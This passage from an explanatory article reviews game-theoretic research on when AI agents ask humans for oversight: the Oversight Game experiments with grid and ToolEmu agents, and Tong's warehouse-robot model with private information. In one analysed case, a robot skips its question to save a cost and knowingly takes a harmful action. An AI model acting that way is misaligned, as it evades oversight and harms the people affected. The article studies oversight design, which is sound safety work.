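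Their main result requires the interaction to be a Markov potential game. In such a game, whenever one player changes its policy, that player's expected reward changes by exactly as much as a single function of both players' policies, called the potential. The human's expected reward is then the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy. The result also requires the ask-burden assumption, which says that this remainder doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. This rules out a human who benefits from the questions themselves.

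Suppose the agent gains 2 by switching from asking to playing in some situation. The potential then also rises by 2, and the human's reward rises by 2 plus the change in the remainder, which is at least zero. In general, switching to playing can't hurt the human if it doesn't hurt the agent.

Most of the difficulty is therefore in the assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, which makes the result immediate. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the human's expected reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.01, the possible loss is 4, equal to the penalty for 40 questions in the first experiment, where each question carried a penalty of 0.1.

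Overman and Bayati also consider a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, questions and oversight. They prove that if safe pairs of policies exist, one of those pairs uses the least oversight. Under that pair, neither player can reduce the oversight penalty by changing only its own policy without risking an unsafe action.

### What the trained agents learned

In the first experiment, a pretrained policy had learned a route to a goal on a small grid before the researchers put lava on the route. The simulated human could recognise moves into lava but didn't know the way, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. During training, the rate of violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent ended up asking the human at 28% of its steps. It had to commit violations to learn when to ask, which is acceptable in a simulation but not where mistakes are irreversible.

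The main experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a collection of simulated tasks for AI assistants with tools. In one, a user asks the assistant to give guests access to a smart lock without making clear who the guests are or how long they need it. Overman and Bayati fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter language model separately for each role, including the human's.

| | Risky states | Safe states |
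|---|---|---|
| The agent asked | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| The simulated human oversaw | 99.8% | 2.7% |

These are averages over ten training runs. In safe states, the agent's rate ranged from 0% to 19.3%. The two models learned to coordinate without communicating, but the experiment can't show whether real people would respond the same way.

The load on a real person would also depend on how common risky steps are. The scenarios had two or three decision points among seven to ten states. If only 1% of steps were risky, 1,000 steps would produce about 10 questions about risky steps and 39 about safe ones, so four in five questions would be unnecessary. A 0.6% rate of missed questions is high when one mistake would be catastrophic. Over 100 risky steps, the agent would have about a 45% chance of failing to ask at least once.

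### When the human has no reason to believe the question

In the Oversight Game, both players have the same information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each player private information. The agent knows how good its proposed action is, and the human knows how much each outcome matters to her.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator on the floor can't see this and believes there is a 30% chance of a hazard. On her scale, the action is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead.

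Asking costs 100, and oversight is free. If the operator treats the question as uninformative, she will trust the robot even when it asks. The robot expects this, so it skips the question to save the 100 and takes an action it knows is harmful. The operator would oversee the robot only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

The outcome changes if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when there is a hazard. The operator then learns from the question what the sensors found, and she stops the robot. The robot doesn't know whether she minds the hazard, and puts the chance that she does at 50%. Even so, the agreement is worth an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more than never asking. Asking is worthwhile whenever the robot puts the chance that she minds above 12%, however rare hazards are.

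Without such an agreement, the operator can still learn from accidents, and in this example one hazardous grasp is enough. Even its mildest outcome is twice as likely with a hazard as without one, so seeing it raises her estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to 46%. But the grasp has a 70% chance of toppling the stack, so this way of learning is useless against irreversible mistakes.

The robot can instead ask even though it expects the operator to ignore its first question. In Tong's model of a slow-reacting operator, she understands the signal only afterwards and oversees from the next round on, so the first harmful action still goes ahead. Tong shows when asking in this way is better than never asking, but how best to combine asking with learning from outcomes remains an open problem.

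A question is also weaker evidence of a hazard if the robot often asks about safe proposals. Suppose only 1% of its proposals are hazardous, and it asks about 99.4% of those and 3.9% of the safe ones, the rates Overman and Bayati measured. A proposal it asks about then has only about a 20% chance of being hazardous. That is below the operator's 34% threshold, so given her costs she should let the robot go ahead. Its questions would change her decision only if it asked about fewer than 2% of its safe proposals.
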